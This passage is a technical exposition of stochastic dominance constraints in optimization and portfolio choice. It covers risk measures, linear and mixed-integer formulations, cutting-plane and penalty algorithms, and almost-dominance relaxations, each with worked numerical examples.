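These reversals come from the axioms. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, explain that the two theories mix different things. In expected-utility theory, a preference must stay the same when each option is replaced, with the same probability, by some third option. In the dual theory, it must stay the same when the payoffs themselves are averaged with a third set of payoffs, scenario by scenario, as long as none of the payoffs involved move in opposite directions from one scenario to another. A sure payment always meets this condition because it is the same in every scenario, which is why adding 10 left the second agent's choice unchanged. The paper derives both theories from the same separation theorem, and the multipliers come from the same kind of argument.

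### Coherent and spectral measures of risk

The rank weights connect dominance constraints to the risk measures that finance uses. Ruszczyński lists four axioms for a coherent risk measure, which he states for costs. For outcomes, where higher is better, they describe a value with these properties:

- It never falls when the outcome improves in some scenarios and worsens in none.
- It rises by a when every payoff rises by a.
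- It doubles when every payoff doubles, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- A mix of two outcomes is worth at least the same mix of their values, so diversification never hurts.

The mean and CVaR satisfy all four. A single quantile, known in finance as value-at-risk, fails the last one. Suppose two independent loans each repay 1 with probability 96% and otherwise nothing. The 5% quantile of each loan is 1. A mix of half of each loan pays less than 1 with probability 7.84%, so its 5% quantile is 1/2. First-order dominance constrains every quantile, and it is also not convex.

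A spectral risk measure values an outcome by a weighted average of its quantiles,

V(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) q_X(p) dp,

where the weights φ(p) are non-negative, never rise with p and integrate to 1. CVaR at level c is the case where φ is 1/c up to c and zero above it. Every spectral measure is an average of CVaRs at different levels. By a theorem of Kusuoka, which Ruszczyński cites, every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution is the worst case over a set of such averages, provided the probability space has no atoms.

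When the objective is the mean, the weights in the Lagrangian are 1 + v′(p). They are non-negative and never rise with p, so dividing them by their integral gives a spectral measure. The investor's weights become 5/3 on the worst third and 2/3 on the rest, which amounts to

V(X) = (2/3)·mean + (1/3)·CVaR at level 1/3.

This is also the lowest expected payoff that an opponent could impose by assigning probability 5/9 to one scenario and 2/9 to each of the other two.

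*Duality between coherent risk measures and stochastic dominance constraints in risk-averse optimization* (2008) presents mean-risk models with coherent, distribution-based risk measures as the dual problems of dominance-constrained models. In *Portfolio Optimization with Risk Control by Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2010) construct equivalent portfolio models with utility functions and with coherent risk measures.

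If an investor drops the benchmark and maximizes the mean plus c times the CVaR at level 1/3, the choice jumps from all risky to all safe at c = 0.5. The semideviation score produces the same kind of jump. Imposing the dominance constraint instead gives c = 0.5 and also selects w = 1/2 from the portfolios that tie at that value.

### Checking only a few levels

Imposing CVaR limits only at the levels where the benchmark's curve bends, here 1/3, 2/3 and 1, does not guarantee dominance. A coin flip that pays 1 or 3 matches the benchmark's CVaR at these levels, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. At level 1/2, however, its CVaR is 1 and the benchmark's is 4/3, so it does not dominate. Someone who needs 2 and has no use for more would prefer the benchmark, because the coin flip leaves them short half the time and the benchmark only a third of the time. Checking the expected shortfall below the thresholds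 1, 2 and 3 would have caught the failure, since at threshold 2 it is 1/2 for the coin flip and 1/3 for the benchmark.

The shortfall from the benchmark between two checked levels is limited. CVaR never falls as the level rises, so if an outcome passes at one level, its CVaR at every higher level is at least the benchmark's CVaR at the level it passed. The shortfall is therefore small on a fine grid but can be large on a coarse one. If the modeller checks only levels 1/3 and 1, a gamble that pays 1 with probability 99% and 101 with probability 1% passes, because the average of its worst third is 1 and its mean is 2. Its CVaR at level 0.99 is 1, while the benchmark's is about 1.99.

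The constraints set no such floor below the lowest checked level. For example, suppose an outcome is −99 with probability 1/300, 2.02 with probability 199/300 and 3 with probability 1/3. Its worst third averages about 1.01, and it passes at all three levels, although the benchmark is never below 1. Adding a check at level 1/300 would rule out this outcome but still allow a loss of 99 with probability 1 in 30,000.

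## First-order and second-order constraints as optimization problems

With finitely many scenarios and linear payoffs, a second-order constraint is convex and becomes part of a linear program, which standard software can solve even at large sizes. A first-order constraint is generally nonconvex and requires binary variables, so solving time can grow exponentially with the number of scenarios.

### Mixing two acceptable assets

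Adding 1 to every payoff turns the earlier example of Y and −Y, with two equally likely scenarios, into a portfolio problem. Asset A pays 0 in the first scenario and 2 in the second, and asset B pays 2 and then 0. The benchmark pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, so each asset has the benchmark's distribution and dominates it in both orders. An investor who puts a share w in A and the rest in B receives 2 − 2w in the first scenario and 2w in the second.

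First-order dominance requires the higher of these payoffs to reach 2, which happens only at w = 0 and w = 1. The half-half mix pays 1 for certain and fails, as the average of Y and −Y did. Second-order dominance requires the smaller payoff to be at least 0 and the two payoffs to sum to at least 2. They sum to 2 for every w, so every mix passes.

The first-order set therefore consists of two isolated points. Norkin and Pichler (2023), in *Portfolio reshaping under 1st order stochastic dominance constraints*, describe first-order problems as much harder than second-order ones because they are non-convex, and note that the permitted region may be disconnected. A solver that starts at w = 0 and makes only small changes finds no other permitted portfolio, even if w = 1 is much better.

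Second-order constraints define a convex set of feasible decisions whenever the outcome is concave in the decision. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) gives a short proof. If two decisions satisfy the constraint, then by concavity the outcome of any mix of them is at least the same mix of their outcomes in every scenario. The shortfall max(t − x, 0) is convex in the outcome x and never rises with x, so the shortfall of the mix is at most the mix of the two shortfalls. Averaging over scenarios preserves this inequality, and since neither decision's expected shortfall exceeds the benchmark's, the mix's doesn't either. The proof also covers higher orders, which average powers of the shortfall. It fails for first order, where the shortfall is replaced by a step function that equals 1 if x ≤ t and 0 otherwise, which is not convex.

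First-order constraints are non-convex when the investor diversifies by mixing payoffs, but convex when the investor can randomize over complete plans. If the investor flips a fair coin and puts everything in A or everything in B, the result is 0 or 2 with equal probability, which passes the first-order test. In general, randomizing between two decisions averages their probabilities P(X ≤ t), so if both are at or below the benchmark's at every t, the average is too.

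### A linear program for second order

Let there be N scenarios with probabilities p_i, and write x_i for the outcome G(z, ξ_i) in scenario i. The benchmark takes the values y_1 < y_2 < … < y_D, and v_k is its expected shortfall below y_k. As in the investor's problem, it is enough to check the thresholds y_1 to y_D. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's original formulation adds one variable s_ik for each pair of scenario and benchmark value, to stand for the shortfall of x_i below y_k:

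maximize f(z) subject to

- s_ik ≥ y_k − x_i and s_ik ≥ 0, for every i and k
- p_1 s_1k + … + p_N s_Nk ≤ v_k, for every k
- z in Z.

The variable s_ik may exceed the true shortfall, but a larger value only makes the limit v_k harder to meet. Suitable values of s therefore exist exactly when the true shortfalls satisfy the constraint. If f and the outcomes are linear in z, and linear inequalities define Z, the problem is a linear program.

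In the two-asset problem, the shortfalls below 2 are 2w and 2 − 2w. Their average is 1 for every w, the same as the benchmark's expected shortfall below 2.

### A mixed-integer program for first order

For first order too, a benchmark with finitely many values requires only finitely many checks: X must be no more likely than Y to fall strictly below each y_k. The difficulty is that a probability counts scenarios, and counting needs variables that are either 0 or 1. Let δ_ik be 1 if scenario i has permission to fall below y_k, and let M be a number larger than any shortfall that could occur. The constraints are:

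- x_i + M δ_ik ≥ y_k, for every i and k
- p_1 δ_1k + … + p_N δ_Nk ≤ P(Y < y_k), for every k
- δ_ik is 0 or 1.

When δ_ik is 0, the outcome must be at least y_k. When it is 1, the term M keeps the inequality from binding. In the two-asset example with threshold 2, one scenario may fall below the threshold. Letting the first do so leads to w = 1, and letting the second do so leads to w = 0. With 1,000 equally likely scenarios and a threshold that the benchmark falls below 10% of the time, there are about 10^140 ways to choose the 100 scenarios that may fall below it, and solving the program requires such a choice at every threshold.

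Solvers search these choices by branch and bound. They let each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is at least as good as the true one and so bounds it. They then pick a fractional δ, solve the program with it fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and repeat. They discard any branch whose bound is worse than the best solution found so far. The method works well if the bounds are close to the true optimal values.

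When M is large, relaxing the binary variables δ can give a weak lower bound. Suppose the investor can buy any amounts a of asset A and b of asset B at a price of 1 per unit, and wants to dominate the benchmark in the first order at the lowest cost. The payoffs are 2b and 2a, and one of them must reach 2, so the lowest cost is 1. If both δs at the threshold 2 can be 1/2, the constraints there become 2b + M/2 ≥ 2 and 2a + M/2 ≥ 2. For any M of 4 or more, buying nothing satisfies both, so the lower bound on the cost is 0. The smallest valid M, which is 2, gives the correct bound of 1.

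Even the smallest valid M can leave a gap when the benchmark has more values. Allowing the binary variables to take fractional values turns the constraint at y_k into a limit of M·P(Y < y_k) on the expected shortfall below y_k. For the earlier benchmark of 1, 2 and 3, no payoff may be below 1, so M can be as small as 2 at the threshold 3, and the limit is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. The second-order constraint lowers this limit to 1. Adding second-order constraints therefore tightens the bounds, and it excludes no permitted decision because first-order dominance implies second-order dominance. Noyan, Rudolf and Ruszczynski (2006) use this idea to propose two convex relaxations of the mixed-integer problem in *Relaxations of linear programming problems with first order stochastic dominance constraints*.

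### Strassen's theorem and the compact formulations

A coupling of two random outcomes places them on a common set of scenarios without changing the distribution of either. Volker Strassen's 1965 theorem characterizes both orders using couplings. X dominates Y in the first order exactly when some coupling makes X at least as large as Y in every scenario. X dominates Y in the second order exactly when some coupling makes X at least as large as the average of Y given X. A certain payoff of 1 dominates the benchmark that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability in the second order, because the benchmark's average is 1. It does not dominate in the first order, because the benchmark pays 2 half the time.

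Luedtke (2008), in *New Formulations for Optimization Under Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, uses this theorem to write both constraints more compactly. Let π_ij be the fraction of scenario i that the coupling assigns to the benchmark value y_j. The constraints are:

- x_i ≥ π_i1 y_1 + … + π_iD y_D, for every i
- π_i1 + … + π_iD = 1 and every π_ij ≥ 0, for every i
- the total probability assigned to the values y_1 to y_j is at most P(Y ≤ y_j), for every j below D.

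Suppose first that every π_ij must be 0 or 1. Each scenario i then has a single benchmark value that its outcome x_i must reach. The third line ensures that the assigned values dominate the benchmark Y in the first order, so X does too, because it is never below them. Conversely, if X dominates Y in the first order, assigning each scenario the largest benchmark value that x_i reaches satisfies every line.

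If the π_ij can be fractions, the outcome x_i only has to reach the average of the values assigned to scenario i. A risk-averse person likes that average at least as much as a lottery over the assigned values, and the lottery over all scenarios dominates Y. X therefore dominates Y in the second order, and the converse follows from Strassen's theorem. The same constraints describe first-order dominance when the π_ij must be whole numbers and second-order dominance when they can be fractions. For the half-half mix, setting every π_ij to 1/2 works, whereas whole numbers would force one of the two scenarios to pay 2. In the purchase problem, the compact formulation gives the correct cost bound of 1 without requiring a choice of M.

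With 1,000 scenarios and a benchmark that takes 1,000 different values, the formulations have the following sizes. The counts exclude the constraints on z and the bounds requiring individual variables to be non-negative or at most 1, which solvers handle with little computation.

| Formulation | Order | Added variables | Added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall variables | Second | 1,000,000 continuous | 1,001,000 |
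| Permissions with M | First | 1,000,000 binary | 1,001,000 |
| Compact | Second | 1,000,000 continuous | 2,999 |
| Compact | First | 1,000,000 binary | 2,999 |

The compact versions cut the number of constraints by a factor of more than 300 but need as many variables. Using a benchmark with few values helps more. With ten values, each version adds only 10,000 variables, and there are 10,010 constraints, or 2,009 in the compact versions.

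Published constraint counts can be hard to compare. Lakshmanan and colleagues compare methods on a problem with eight assets and 22 years of returns, where the benchmark holds all the assets equally. They count 506 second-order constraints for Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's linear program, 550 for one that Timo Kuosmanen published in 2004, and 3 for their own method. All three methods find the same portfolio, with a mean return of 11.00%, against about 10.65% for the benchmark. Kuosmanen's program, like Luedtke's, uses a matrix that links scenarios to benchmark values, and 484 of its 550 constraints appear to require that the matrix entries be non-negative, which would leave 66 others. The count of 3 is not directly comparable with the other two, because those 3 constraints are nonlinear and their thresholds move as the portfolio changes, so the solver has to locate them during the calculation.

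Dai and colleagues object that in all the standard reformulations, the number of added variables grows with the square of the number of values, reaching 100 million at 10,000 scenarios. Cutting-plane and gradient methods avoid writing out all of these variables.

### Second order as the convex relaxation of first order

Luedtke's relaxation reflects a more general fact, which Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove in their paper on convexification. When all scenarios are equally likely, the outcomes that dominate Y in the second order form the smallest convex set containing those that dominate it in the first order.

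The proof starts from a matrix like Luedtke's. With N equally likely scenarios, we can choose the fractions π_ij so that every row and column adds up to 1. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, any such matrix is an average of permutation matrices, which only reshuffle the benchmark's payoffs among the scenarios. An outcome X that dominates Y in the second order is therefore at least as large, scenario by scenario, as an average of reshuffled copies of Y. Each copy has the same distribution as Y, so adding to every copy the amount by which X exceeds the average gives outcomes that dominate Y in the first order and average exactly to X. For example, a guaranteed payoff of 2 is the average of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2).

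A convex constraint on outcomes that admits every outcome dominating Y in the first order must also admit the averages of those outcomes. These averages include every outcome that dominates Y in the second order, so no convex constraint can be a tighter relaxation of the first-order constraint than the second-order constraint.

This result can fail when scenarios have unequal probabilities. In Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's counterexample, Y equals −1 in a scenario with probability 1/3 and 1 in a scenario with probability 2/3. An outcome that dominates Y in the first order must be at least 1 in the likelier scenario, because its probability of falling below 1 may not exceed 1/3. It must be at least −1 in the other scenario. The outcomes that meet both conditions form a convex set, but this set excludes the constant outcome 1/3, the mean of Y, which dominates Y in the second order. Splitting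 the likelier scenario into two equally likely ones restores the result, because the value −1 can then occur in any of the three scenarios. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that on a probability space where every event can be split into equally likely halves, averages of first-order dominating outcomes can approximate any second-order dominating outcome as closely as desired.

The theorem covers all conceivable outcomes, but an optimizer can choose only among the available decisions. For the benchmark of 1, 2 and 3, the first-order constraint allowed the investor a risky share from 1/4 to 1/2, and the second-order constraint allowed any share from 0 to 1/2. The first-order set is an interval, so it is its own convex hull, yet the second-order set is larger. The safe asset is an average of reshuffled benchmarks, but the investor cannot buy the reshuffled benchmarks themselves. The first-order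 set can even be empty when the second-order set is not. If a rule caps each of the assets A and B at 90% of the portfolio, the second-order constraint allows every mix from 10% to 90%, and the first-order constraint allows none.

A modeller can solve the second-order relaxation first and test whether its solution also dominates the benchmark in the first order. If it does, it is optimal for the first-order problem, because the relaxation allows every decision that the first-order problem allows. In the investor's problem, w = 1/2 passes this test, so the binary variables are unnecessary.

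When the test fails, the second-order optimum still bounds the first-order optimum. Noyan and Ruszczyński (2008), in *Valid Inequalities and Restrictions for Stochastic Programming Problems*, add linear inequalities to tighten this bound and build feasible solutions with heuristics, one of which uses conditional value-at-risk. Norkin and Pichler search directly for the global optimum when the outcome, such as wealth after transaction costs, is not linear in the decision. Their examples have at most ten assets.

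### When first order is worth its cost

A first-order constraint makes sense when some of the people affected may not be risk-averse, like the debtor for whom anything less than 3 is useless. It also gives the decision-maker more freedom in choosing the objective. Norkin and Pichler require every quantile of the return to be at least as high as the benchmark's, then maximize the average of the low returns for a cautious investor or of the high returns for a risk-seeking one.

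Another reason to use a first-order constraint is that the outcome scale may have no meaningful unit. Suppose the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are ratings, and someone relabels them 0, 1 and 4, which keeps their order. Before the relabelling, a certain rating of 1 dominates a benchmark with equal chances of 0 and 2 in the second order. Afterwards it does not, because the benchmark has equal chances of 0 and 4 and a mean of 2. First-order comparisons never change under such a relabelling, because they use only the ranking of the outcomes. Scores for the harmfulness of an answer may well lack a meaningful unit, since it is hard to say whether the step from 1 to 2 is as bad as the step from 8 to 9.

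For a risk-averse investor with monetary payoffs, a first-order constraint is usually a poor choice even when computing time is not a concern. Suppose the returns of the portfolio and the benchmark are both normally distributed. If their standard deviations differ, their cumulative distribution functions cross, so first-order dominance at every threshold requires the portfolio to have the same standard deviation as the benchmark and at least as high a mean. A portfolio with the same mean and half the volatility fails, because the benchmark is more likely to produce very high returns. Second-order dominance requires a mean at least as high and a standard deviation no higher, which is what a risk-averse investor wants.

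When only one or two levels matter, a modeller can combine the second-order constraint with first-order constraints at just those levels. The debtor could impose the second-order constraint and add a chance constraint requiring the portfolio to be no more likely than the benchmark to pay less than 3. With 1,000 scenarios, this needs 1,000 binary variables instead of the million needed for the full first-order constraint.

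## Algorithms and relaxations for large problems

The linear program for second-order dominance has a shortfall variable for every pair of scenario and benchmark value, but usually few of its inequalities bind at the optimum. A cutting-plane method avoids these variables by starting without the dominance constraint and adding parts of it only when a solution violates them.

### Adding constraints as solutions violate them

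The method uses the fact that the expected shortfall below t is the maximum, over all sets J of scenarios, of the sum of p_i(t − x_i) over J. Here p_i is the probability of scenario i and x_i is the decision's outcome there. The sum is largest when J consists of the scenarios with outcomes below t. Limiting the expected shortfall is therefore the same as limiting this sum for every J. N scenarios have 2^N sets, far too many to write down, but for any particular decision it is enough to check the set of scenarios with outcomes below t.

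Each round has three steps:

1. Solve the problem with the inequalities collected so far.
2. Compare the solution's expected shortfall with the benchmark's at each benchmark value, and stop if it is never larger.
3. Otherwise, take the threshold t with the largest excess and the set J of scenarios that fall below it. Add the inequality, or cut, that limits the sum over J to the benchmark's expected shortfall below t.

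In the investor's problem, the first round has no cuts and gives w = 1, with payoffs of 0, 3 and 6. The expected shortfall exceeds the benchmark's by 1/3 at both thresholds 1 and 2. We add a cut at threshold 2, where only the first scenario falls short, which gives (2 − (2 − 2w))/3 ≤ 1/3, or w ≤ 1/2. The second round gives w = 1/2, which satisfies the constraint at every threshold. The single cut replaces the 9 shortfall variables and 12 constraints of the full linear program.

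A cut never removes a feasible decision, because the sum over a fixed set J is at most the true expected shortfall. Each round therefore solves a relaxation, so the first solution that satisfies the full constraint is optimal, and the objective value of any earlier solution bounds the optimal value.

The main versions differ in how many cuts they add per round. *Exact penalization, level function method, and modified cutting-plane method for stochastic programs* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes two earlier ones. Rudolf and Ruszczyński (2008) take the scenario set from one violated threshold and impose it at every threshold, while Fábián, Mitra and Roman (2011) give each threshold its own set. Fábián and his co-authors also describe a version for linear problems that adds a cut only at the threshold with the largest excess. Sun and colleagues extend this version to outcomes that are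 concave in the decision by replacing each outcome in the cut with its tangent at the current solution. The tangent never lies below the outcome, so the cut remains valid.

Sun and colleagues tested the methods on a portfolio of 93 London stocks with 200 daily returns and a transaction cost that makes the outcome nonlinear. The single-cut version took 1.4 minutes and the version with a cut at every threshold took 35.5 minutes, and they produced almost identical portfolios. Much of the time difference is probably due to the solvers. The slower version kept the nonlinear outcomes in its cuts and needed a general nonlinear solver, while the faster one used tangents and could use a linear solver.

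Cuts can also compare outcomes by rank. In *A Solver for Problems with Second-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, Zverovich, Mitra and Fábián (2013) assume equally likely scenarios. They find the fraction of worst outcomes for which the portfolio falls furthest behind the benchmark, and build a cut from the scenarios in that fraction. Their model maximizes the certain amount that can be added to the benchmark with the portfolio still dominating it. For the investor, the solution is w = 1/3, which pays 4/3, 7/3 and 10/3, exactly the benchmark plus 1/3. Their solver handled 30,000 scenarios, between 2 and 6.5 times faster than their older implementation. With 30,000 benchmark values as well, the full linear program would have 900 million shortfall variables.

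### Penalties in place of the constraint

Sun and colleagues also drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the objective, equal to ρ times the largest excess in expected shortfall. When w is above 1/2, the investor's largest excess is (2w − 1)/3, so the penalized objective is

2 + w − ρ(2w − 1)/3.

For ρ below 1.5, the penalized objective increases up to w = 1, and for ρ above 1.5 it peaks at w = 1/2. The critical value, 1.5, is the multiplier found earlier. A penalty that gives the exact solution at a finite ρ is called exact.

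The proof that a finite ρ is enough requires strict feasibility, which fails at the benchmark's lowest value. Sun and colleagues get around this by letting J range only over non-empty sets, which leaves the permitted decisions unchanged. Strict feasibility then holds whenever some decision dominates the benchmark in the first order and always pays more than the benchmark's worst outcome. The decision w = 1/4 does both. Its payoffs are all at least 1.5, so at threshold 1 the largest sum is (1 − 1.5)/3 = −1/6, strictly below the limit of zero.

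Their proof shows that a safe value for ρ is the steepest slope of the objective times the diameter of the permitted set, divided by the smallest slack in the constraint. For the investor this value is 1 × 1/2 ÷ 1/6 = 3, twice what is needed. In one of their tests it was 1,800. In practice they start with ρ = 100 and multiply it by ten until the solution meets the constraint.

The penalized objective has kinks, so it is optimized with a level-function method. At each point, the slope of the objective shows which half of the decision space could contain a better point. The method computes the greatest depth at which a point can lie inside all the half-spaces found so far, then moves from the best point so far to the nearest point at least half that deep. It stops when the greatest depth is below 0.0001. On the portfolio of 93 stocks, this took 1.0 minute. With the number of assets fixed and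 up to 3,000 observations, both this method and the single-cut method took about 12 seconds or less. The theory does not explain this speed, since the worst-case bound for a decision set of diameter 1 is over 500 million rounds.

### The Light Stochastic Dominance Solver

The methods above evaluate every scenario in each round. The Light Stochastic Dominance Solver of Dai and colleagues draws new samples at each step instead:

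1. Draw N outcomes of the current decision and N values of the benchmark.
2. Find the sampled thresholds at which the decision's average shortfall exceeds the benchmark's.
3. Average the functions −max(t − x, 0) over those thresholds. The result is a risk-averse utility function that ranks the current decision below the benchmark.
4. Move the decision a small step in the direction that most increases the objective plus the average utility of the sampled outcomes, then discard the samples and the function.

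The threshold with the largest excess would give the most damaging utility function, but Dai and colleagues argue that using the average preserves convergence. Memory grows linearly with N, and computing time per step roughly linearly, whereas the linear program needs memory proportional to N² and time of order N³.

The method is fast partly because it restricts the utility functions. In the exact Lagrangian the penalty can grow without limit, but here the total weight on the thresholds is a constant λ whenever there is a violation, so the method solves a problem with a fixed penalty weight. Dai and colleagues set λ to 1 in their analysis and say that users can tune it. For the investor, λ = 1 is below the critical value of 1.5, so the solver would settle at w = 1. If the objective never exceeds C in absolute value, a λ of at least 2C/ε keeps the violation within ε. With C = 3 and ε = 0.01,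 this bound gives λ = 600, although 1.5 is nearly enough.

Bounding the weights makes learning from samples possible. A decision that satisfies the constraint will often appear to violate it in a finite sample, and with unlimited weights the penalty for that apparent violation would be unlimited. With bounded weights and a concave problem, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T. This error is measured from the best value of the penalized problem, so it does not include the harm done by setting λ too small. The theorem covers only second-order constraints. For first-order constraints, the utility functions are steps with no useful slope, so the solver replaces them with smooth curves.

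Dai and colleagues measure the remaining violation by the share of thresholds at which the constraint fails. On the eight-asset problem from the last section, their solver found the second-order optimum with no violation. Under the first-order constraint, its return was within 0.19% of the optimum, and the constraint failed at 5.4% of thresholds. When the second-order linear program was used as a relaxation of the first-order problem, its return was off by 3.4%, and the first-order constraint failed at 26% of thresholds.

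In larger tests with up to 100 Nasdaq stocks, the linear and mixed-integer programs could use at most 512 samples within the one-hour limit. The light solver drew 512 new samples at each of about 10,000 steps and finished each portfolio problem within 30 minutes, with almost no constraint violation for most random seeds. For 100 stocks, its portfolio had a smaller worst loss than the benchmark but a slightly higher standard deviation (1.16 against 1.12), which second-order dominance allows when the mean is also higher. Dai and colleagues evaluated the portfolios on the same returns they had used to fit the sampling distribution, so the results do not measure performance on new data. On the warehouse problem with 100 regions, an hour on a graphics processor gave a cost of 52.35 with failures at 0.05% of thresholds, compared with 60.53 and 0.08% after an hour on ordinary processors.

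For second-order constraints, the share of thresholds where the constraint fails limits how large the violations can be. The difference between two expected shortfalls changes by at most 1 per unit of the threshold t, so a violation of size h at one threshold means the constraint fails over a stretch at least h long. If it fails on 0.05% of the interval, no violation can exceed 0.05% of the interval's width. First-order constraints have no such limit. A guaranteed payoff of 0.999 fails against a guaranteed benchmark of 1 only at thresholds between 0.999 and 1, but there the two cumulative probabilities differ by 1.

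### A tolerance on every shortfall

Some methods relax the constraint on purpose, either to make the problem easier to solve or because no decision dominates the benchmark. The simplest relaxation adds a tolerance ε to every limit:

E[max(t − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(t − Y, 0)] + ε for every threshold t.

Sun and colleagues attribute this version to Jian Hu, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Sanjay Mehrotra. Any decision that meets the original constraint meets this one with slack at every threshold, so strict feasibility holds. With ε = 0.01, the investor's largest permitted share rises from 0.5 to 0.515, and the worst payoff falls from 1 to 0.97.

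The tolerance limits the average excess shortfall but not the size of any single loss. A gamble that loses 99 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise pays 3 also passes at ε = 0.01, and so does one that loses 9,999 with probability 1 in a million and otherwise pays 3. A loss can fall twice as far below the benchmark's worst outcome if its probability is halved.

### The distance to the nearest dominating distribution

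Dentcheva and Yi show that the tolerance limits a distance between distributions. They use the simplest optimal-transport (Wasserstein) distance, which is the average amount by which one must move the outcomes of one distribution, rank by rank, to turn it into another. The distance from X to the nearest distribution that dominates Y in the second order equals the largest excess in expected shortfall. A decision therefore meets the constraint with tolerance ε exactly when this distance is at most ε.

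For the all-risky portfolio, with payoffs of 0, 3 and 6, the largest excess is 1/3. The payoff of 0 has probability 1/3, so raising it to 1 increases the mean by 1/3. The resulting payoffs of 1, 3 and 6 dominate the benchmark. A nearest dominating distribution can always be reached by only raising outcomes, so the distance is the smallest average increase that achieves dominance.

Dentcheva and Yi subtract the distance, multiplied by α, from the objective instead of fixing ε, and solve the resulting problem with cutting planes. They tested this on an emergency relief plan with 2,700 scenarios.

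| α | Expected cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,837 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 2,868 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 2,894 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2,948 | 0 |

At α = 50, the method took 32 seconds and reached the same plan as an existing cutting method that enforces the constraint exactly. With a benchmark that no plan could meet, setting α = 5 reduced the distance from 79.69 to 45.21 and raised the expected cost to 2,923.03. That cost is exactly 45.21 above the benchmark's mean, so all of the remaining distance came from the higher average cost.

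Dentcheva and Yi state that, if some decision dominates the benchmark, the penalty is exact once α is at least the Lipschitz constant of the objective, which is the fastest rate at which it changes with the decision. The investor's problem is a counterexample. The mean is 2 + w, so the constant is 1, but at α = 1 the best penalized choice is w = 1, which violates the constraint. The theorem they cite is for a penalty on a decision's distance from the permitted decisions, while their penalty uses the distance between outcome distributions. For w above 1/2, raising w by 0.1 raises the mean by 0.1 but the distance between distributions by only 0.067, so α has to reach 1.5. Dentcheva and Yi also suggest raising α whenever a violation remains, which does not depend on the bound.

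### Almost stochastic dominance

*Preferred by “All” and Preferred by “Most” Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) relaxes dominance for a different reason. Even a tiny violation can prevent dominance, because the otherwise dominated option has higher expected utility under a few extreme utility functions. Such functions presumably describe very few investors, so almost stochastic dominance excludes them.

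Luo, Chen and Jaillet (2024) refine the second-order rule in *Portfolio Optimization Based on Almost Second-degree Stochastic Dominance*. Their definition compares the curves of X's and Y's expected shortfall below t, as t runs over the range of possible payoffs. X almost dominates Y at level τ > 1 if X's mean is at least as high and the area between the curves where X's shortfall is lower is at least τ times the area where it is higher. Equivalently, X is at least as good as Y for every risk-averse person whose utility function has a second derivative that varies by a factor of at most τ.

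The table compares this area ratio with the largest excess for three outcomes, using the benchmark of 1, 2 and 3 and a payoff range that ends at 6.

| Outcome | Largest excess in expected shortfall | Area ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 or 6, equally likely | 0.33 | 2.25 |
| −99 with probability 1 in 10,000, otherwise 3 | 0.01 | 7.6 |
| −9,999 with probability 1 in 1,000,000, otherwise 3 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

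The tolerance treats the two rare losses alike. Almost dominance, by contrast, accepts the smaller one for any τ up to 7.6 and never accepts the larger one, because the area of the violation grows with the square of the loss. But it also accepts the all-risky portfolio for τ up to 2.25, because the chance of a payoff of 6 makes up for the chance of a payoff of 0. Acceptance depends on the range as well as on τ. Extending the upper end of the range from 6 to 10 raises that portfolio's ratio to 8.25, although none of its payoffs have changed.

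Luo and colleagues cite the objection that the rule excludes the wrong utility functions. It keeps every quadratic function, because a quadratic's second derivative is constant. The logarithm is a standard model of risk aversion, but its second derivative varies by a factor of 100 between wealth of 1 and 10, so any τ below 100 excludes it.

Almost dominance is also harder to compute. Lizyayev and Ruszczynski (2012), in *Tractable Almost Stochastic Dominance*, call the search for a dominating portfolio under Leshno and Levy's rule computationally prohibitive and propose another version. Lizyayev (2010), in *Stochastic Dominance in Portfolio Analysis and Asset Pricing*, reports that a simple linear program can find a dominating portfolio under the new version. The tolerance ε also requires only a linear program, since it just raises the limits in the existing one.

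Luo and colleagues keep the area rule but approximate it. They replace the portfolio's distribution with a slightly riskier one on a grid of payoffs, so that any portfolio that passes the approximate test also passes the exact one. They then find the best such portfolio with cutting planes, bound how far it can be from the optimum, and refine the grid. On 49 industry portfolios, the procedure converged in a few rounds. The resulting portfolios generally earned higher average excess returns on later data than portfolios chosen under ordinary second-order dominance, and carried more risk.

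## Portfolios that must dominate an index

Dominance constraints have been applied to portfolio choice longer than to any other problem, so portfolio studies offer the best evidence on whether a portfolio that dominates an index on past returns still dominates it later. In the most detailed recent test, such portfolios usually did not.

### The 2006 model

The investor in the earlier examples had two assets and three scenarios. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2006), in *Portfolio Optimization With Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, allow any number of assets and take the scenarios from history. Each past week counts as one equally likely scenario, and the portfolio's return in that week is the weighted average of its assets' returns. With non-negative weights x that add up to 1, the problem is:

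maximize E[R(x)] subject to R(x) dominating Y in the second order.

R(x) is the portfolio's return and Y is the benchmark's.

They applied the model to 719 assets and 616 weekly returns from spring 1990 to spring 2002. Each of their four benchmarks gave equal weight to the 26, 54, 82 or 200 assets with the highest average returns over those same 12 years. Nobody could have known in 1990 which assets these would be, so the exercise illustrates the model but does not test it as an investment strategy. The full linear program would need 616 × 616 = 379,456 shortfall variables, so they solved the dual problem, which searches over utility functions.

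The implied utility function is x + u(x), where u is the multiplier. For the benchmark of 26 assets, it is a straight line over almost the whole range of returns and penalizes only very negative ones. The benchmark of 200 assets is more diversified and less risky, and its utility function is steeper and curves even at positive returns. Among the three benchmarks with a mean of 2, safer ones also implied more aversion to risk. All four functions have complicated shapes that an investor could hardly have written down in advance, which supports asking investors for a benchmark instead.

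### Beating an index by a margin

An index fund copies a market index at low cost. Cesarone and Puerto (2024), in *New approximate stochastic dominance approaches for Enhanced Indexation models*, call it well known that active managers are unlikely to earn more than their benchmarks, which explains the appeal of index funds. In enhanced indexing, the manager stays close to the index but tries to earn somewhat more without much added risk. Second-order dominance suits this aim because every risk-averse investor would accept a dominating portfolio in exchange for the index.

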